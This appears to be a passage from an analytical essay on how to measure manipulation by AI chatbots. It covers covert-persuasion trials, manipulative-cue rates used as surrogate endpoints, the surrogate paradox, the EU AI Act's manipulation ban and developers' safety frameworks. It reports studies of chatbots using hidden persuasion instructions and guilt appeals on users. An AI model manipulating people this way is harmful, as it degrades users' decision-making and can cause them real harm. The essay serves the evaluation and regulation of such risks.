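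The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, support would shift by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, although the first shift could easily be zero.

Rarity was only part of the reason. The chatbot brought up basic income in just 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to prompt economic discussions. Assignment to the covert version increased the share of people who met its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the assignment effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who met the argument because of their assignment, which is still far below 0.36. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of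 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

The trial is good evidence that laboratory effects can greatly exaggerate how much a restrained, hidden instruction would change political opinion. It is weaker evidence about harms that begin with subjects users raise themselves, because a person in distress may return to the same subject every night, giving the chatbot many chances to use the tactic. Estimating harm in use therefore requires knowing both how often people in each situation encounter the tactic and how it affects them when they do.

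### The cue rate as a surrogate endpoint

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cue rate might help developers judge a model before release. The idea is attractive because measuring harm takes time. Medical researchers use surrogate endpoints in the same way, measuring something that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage for survival.

The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths, but later trials found that the drug increased the risk of death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes, researchers randomly assigned heart attack survivors to one of three such drugs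 or a placebo, and the drugs killed more patients than they saved.

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate causes the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate by 62 percentage points and a good surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. The treatment still lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points, because it improves the surrogate mainly in people who gain almost nothing from that and worsens it in people whose outcome depends on it.

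The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The Prentice criterion is:

Y ⊥ T, given S

Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they had. For chatbots, the treatment T is the model, the surrogate S is whether the user met a manipulative cue, and the outcome Y is harm. Among users who met a cue, the rate of harm must then be the same for every model, and the same must hold among users who didn't. This standard is demanding because the cues have to account for the whole difference in harm between models. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example that satisfies the criterion although the paradox still occurs for individuals.

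### Two models with misleading cue rates

Suppose that 80% of users are resilient and 20% are vulnerable. Without a manipulative cue, 1% of resilient users and 10% of vulnerable users are harmed. A cue raises these rates to 2% and 30%. Model A uses cues on 40% of users in each group, while Model B uses them on 10% of resilient users and 60% of vulnerable users. Each conversation has one response, so the cue rate is also the share of users who see a cue.

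| Per 10,000 users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient users who meet a cue | 3,200 | 800 |
| Vulnerable users who meet a cue | 800 | 1,200 |
| Cue rate | 40% | 20% |
| Users harmed | 472 | 528 |

A developer who studied only model A would find that 7.6% of users who saw a cue came to harm, compared with 2.8% of those who didn't. Because model A uses cues equally often on both groups, this difference of 4.8 points is the true average effect of a cue. The developer would expect 376 of every 10,000 users to come to harm with model B, which has half the cue rate, but the actual number is 528, more than with model A.

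Testing the Prentice criterion would reveal the problem, because among users who met a cue, 18.8% come to harm with model B, compared with 7.6% with model A. But the test requires data on harm from model B, which the developer hoped to avoid collecting.

Yin and colleagues offer a test that needs outcome data only from the older treatment. They show that the paradox is impossible if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome is large enough. With the example's figures, a cue would have to raise the chance of harm by more than 78 percentage points for the developer to be sure, from cue rates and model A's results alone, that model B was safer. Real tactics are very unlikely to have such large effects.

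*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that help judge this risk without a formal test. One is whether the treatment affects different people from those whose outcomes depend on the surrogate, as happens with model B. Another is whether confounding produced the association between surrogate and outcome, as it may have with the cues in the DeepMind transcripts.

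The treatment might also do harm by another route. A new model might make fewer guilt appeals but more false claims. Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues do not include invented statistics, and users may not notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that the persuader had lied (0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

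### What would validate a cue rate

To use cue rates as forecasts of harm, developers would need to know the effect of a cue in each kind of situation, from trials that randomized it. They could then calculate:

predicted extra harm = sum over situations of (share of users × cue rate × effect of a cue)

For model B, this gives 0.8 × 10% × 1 point + 0.2 × 60% × 20 points, or 2.48 points. Adding the 2.8% of users who would come to harm without any cues gives the correct 5.28%. The calculation works because it treats the two groups separately, which the developer could not do without knowing which users were vulnerable.

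A convincing validation would randomize the same cues in several models, use the results to predict the harm another model would cause, and only then measure that harm. It would have to cover each domain and population where the developer meant to use the prediction. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States showed a difference in outcomes, and results in one domain did not predict results in another. Evidence that guilt appeals change British opinions on transport would therefore be a poor basis for approving a health chatbot in India.

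Developers would also need cue rates from realistic conversations. The DeepMind model's cue rate was more than twice as high with simulated users as with real ones, so developers' forecasts based on simulations could be badly wrong even if they knew the cues' exact effects.

### If manipulation is wrong in itself

Much of this doesn't matter if the aim is to measure process harm, which Akbulut and colleagues think manipulation always causes. On this view, a cue rate directly measures how often the model does something wrong, and a developer can reduce it without waiting for proof that anyone lost money or became ill. People judge one another this way too, and think a salesman who lies to every customer has behaved badly even if none of them buys.

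This is a good reason to measure and reduce manipulative cues, but the cue rate is an incomplete measure of process harm. It counts a mild appeal to guilt and a cruel one equally, and it leaves out manipulation that is not on the list. El-Sayed and colleagues also define manipulation partly as influence likely to degrade a person's decision-making, so deciding whether a phrase meets that definition requires evidence about its effects on people. Developers can reasonably remove a cue on less evidence than they would need to claim that removing it has made users safer.

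### What the law asks

European law addresses both kinds of harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Applying the quoted phrase means comparing two potential outcomes, what the person did and what they would have done without the technique.

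The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* always require a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the significant harm. The effects need not have happened yet if there is enough indication that they are likely. Authorities should judge this from the circumstances of the case, scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-world effects. They normally consider an average member of the affected group, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation was highly personalized.

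The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission accepts that a model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, though it excludes incidental manipulation where the provider has taken suitable precautions. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

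Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the test. A cue rate helps show that a system uses manipulative techniques, and a randomized comparison with another source of information helps show that the system changes behaviour. An authority would also need evidence linking the technique to the change in behaviour, which neither provides. "Plausible" is a lower standard than a statistician would set for a causal estimate, so a trial of the technique that measures a proxy for harm might well be enough. A correlation from transcripts alone is much weaker support, since even its direction may be wrong.

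*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025 and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that this added two prohibitions to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* notes that the regulation postponed other parts of the Act but withdrew nothing already in force, so the ban on harmful manipulation still stands. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

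The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for developers under the same Act. Akbulut and colleagues read both the Act and the Code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. If they are right, a low cue rate alone would not show that a model poses little risk of harmful manipulation.

### How developers use the evidence

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, sets critical capability levels. These are thresholds at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm without further safeguards. King reported in March 2026 that the company had added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could cause severe harm.

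The company tested Gemini 3 Pro with the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe. Its model card and safety report came out before the paper that reported the cue rates, so the published assessment rested mainly on how far the model changed beliefs and behaviour. That focus is sensible for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do to people when instructed to manipulate them. A total effect measures this without identifying which tactic was responsible. But the outcomes were still proxies for harm, and King warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

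Attribution matters more when developers choose safeguards. King writes that the results suggest some tactics may be more likely than others to produce harmful outcomes, and calls for more research. This claim rests on the correlation between cues and belief change, which is weak evidence about persuasion and no evidence about harm.

Akbulut and colleagues also point to documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that mention manipulation or related ideas. A model card that reports a cue rate, a persuasion score or a successful safeguard would be much easier to interpret if it also specified the kind of evidence behind the claim.

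### Grades of evidence

The table lists evidence about a tactic from weakest to strongest. Even the strongest evidence concerns average effects, not the effect on a particular person.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The tactic appears in conversations that end in a belief change | The model uses the tactic, and its effect is worth testing |
| The tactic and belief change are correlated after adjustment for the conversation | The tactic changes beliefs, if the adjustment covers everything that influenced both |
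| People randomly assigned to the model change their beliefs more than a control group | The model changes beliefs, by whatever means |
| People randomly assigned to a model with an added or removed instruction change their beliefs by a different amount | The instruction changes beliefs; the tactic does too, if the instruction works only through it |
| Researchers randomize the tactic itself and measure beliefs | The tactic, as the trial delivered it, changes beliefs in these people |
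| Researchers randomize the tactic and measure behaviour, with a follow-up | The tactic changes what these people do, for at least as long as the effect lasts |
| Researchers randomize the tactic and measure an outcome that leaves people worse off | The tactic causes that harm in this setting |
| Several teams repeat the last result across models, domains and populations, and use it to predict harm from a new model | The tactic causes harm across the settings tested, and its rate of use in each can help to forecast harm before release |
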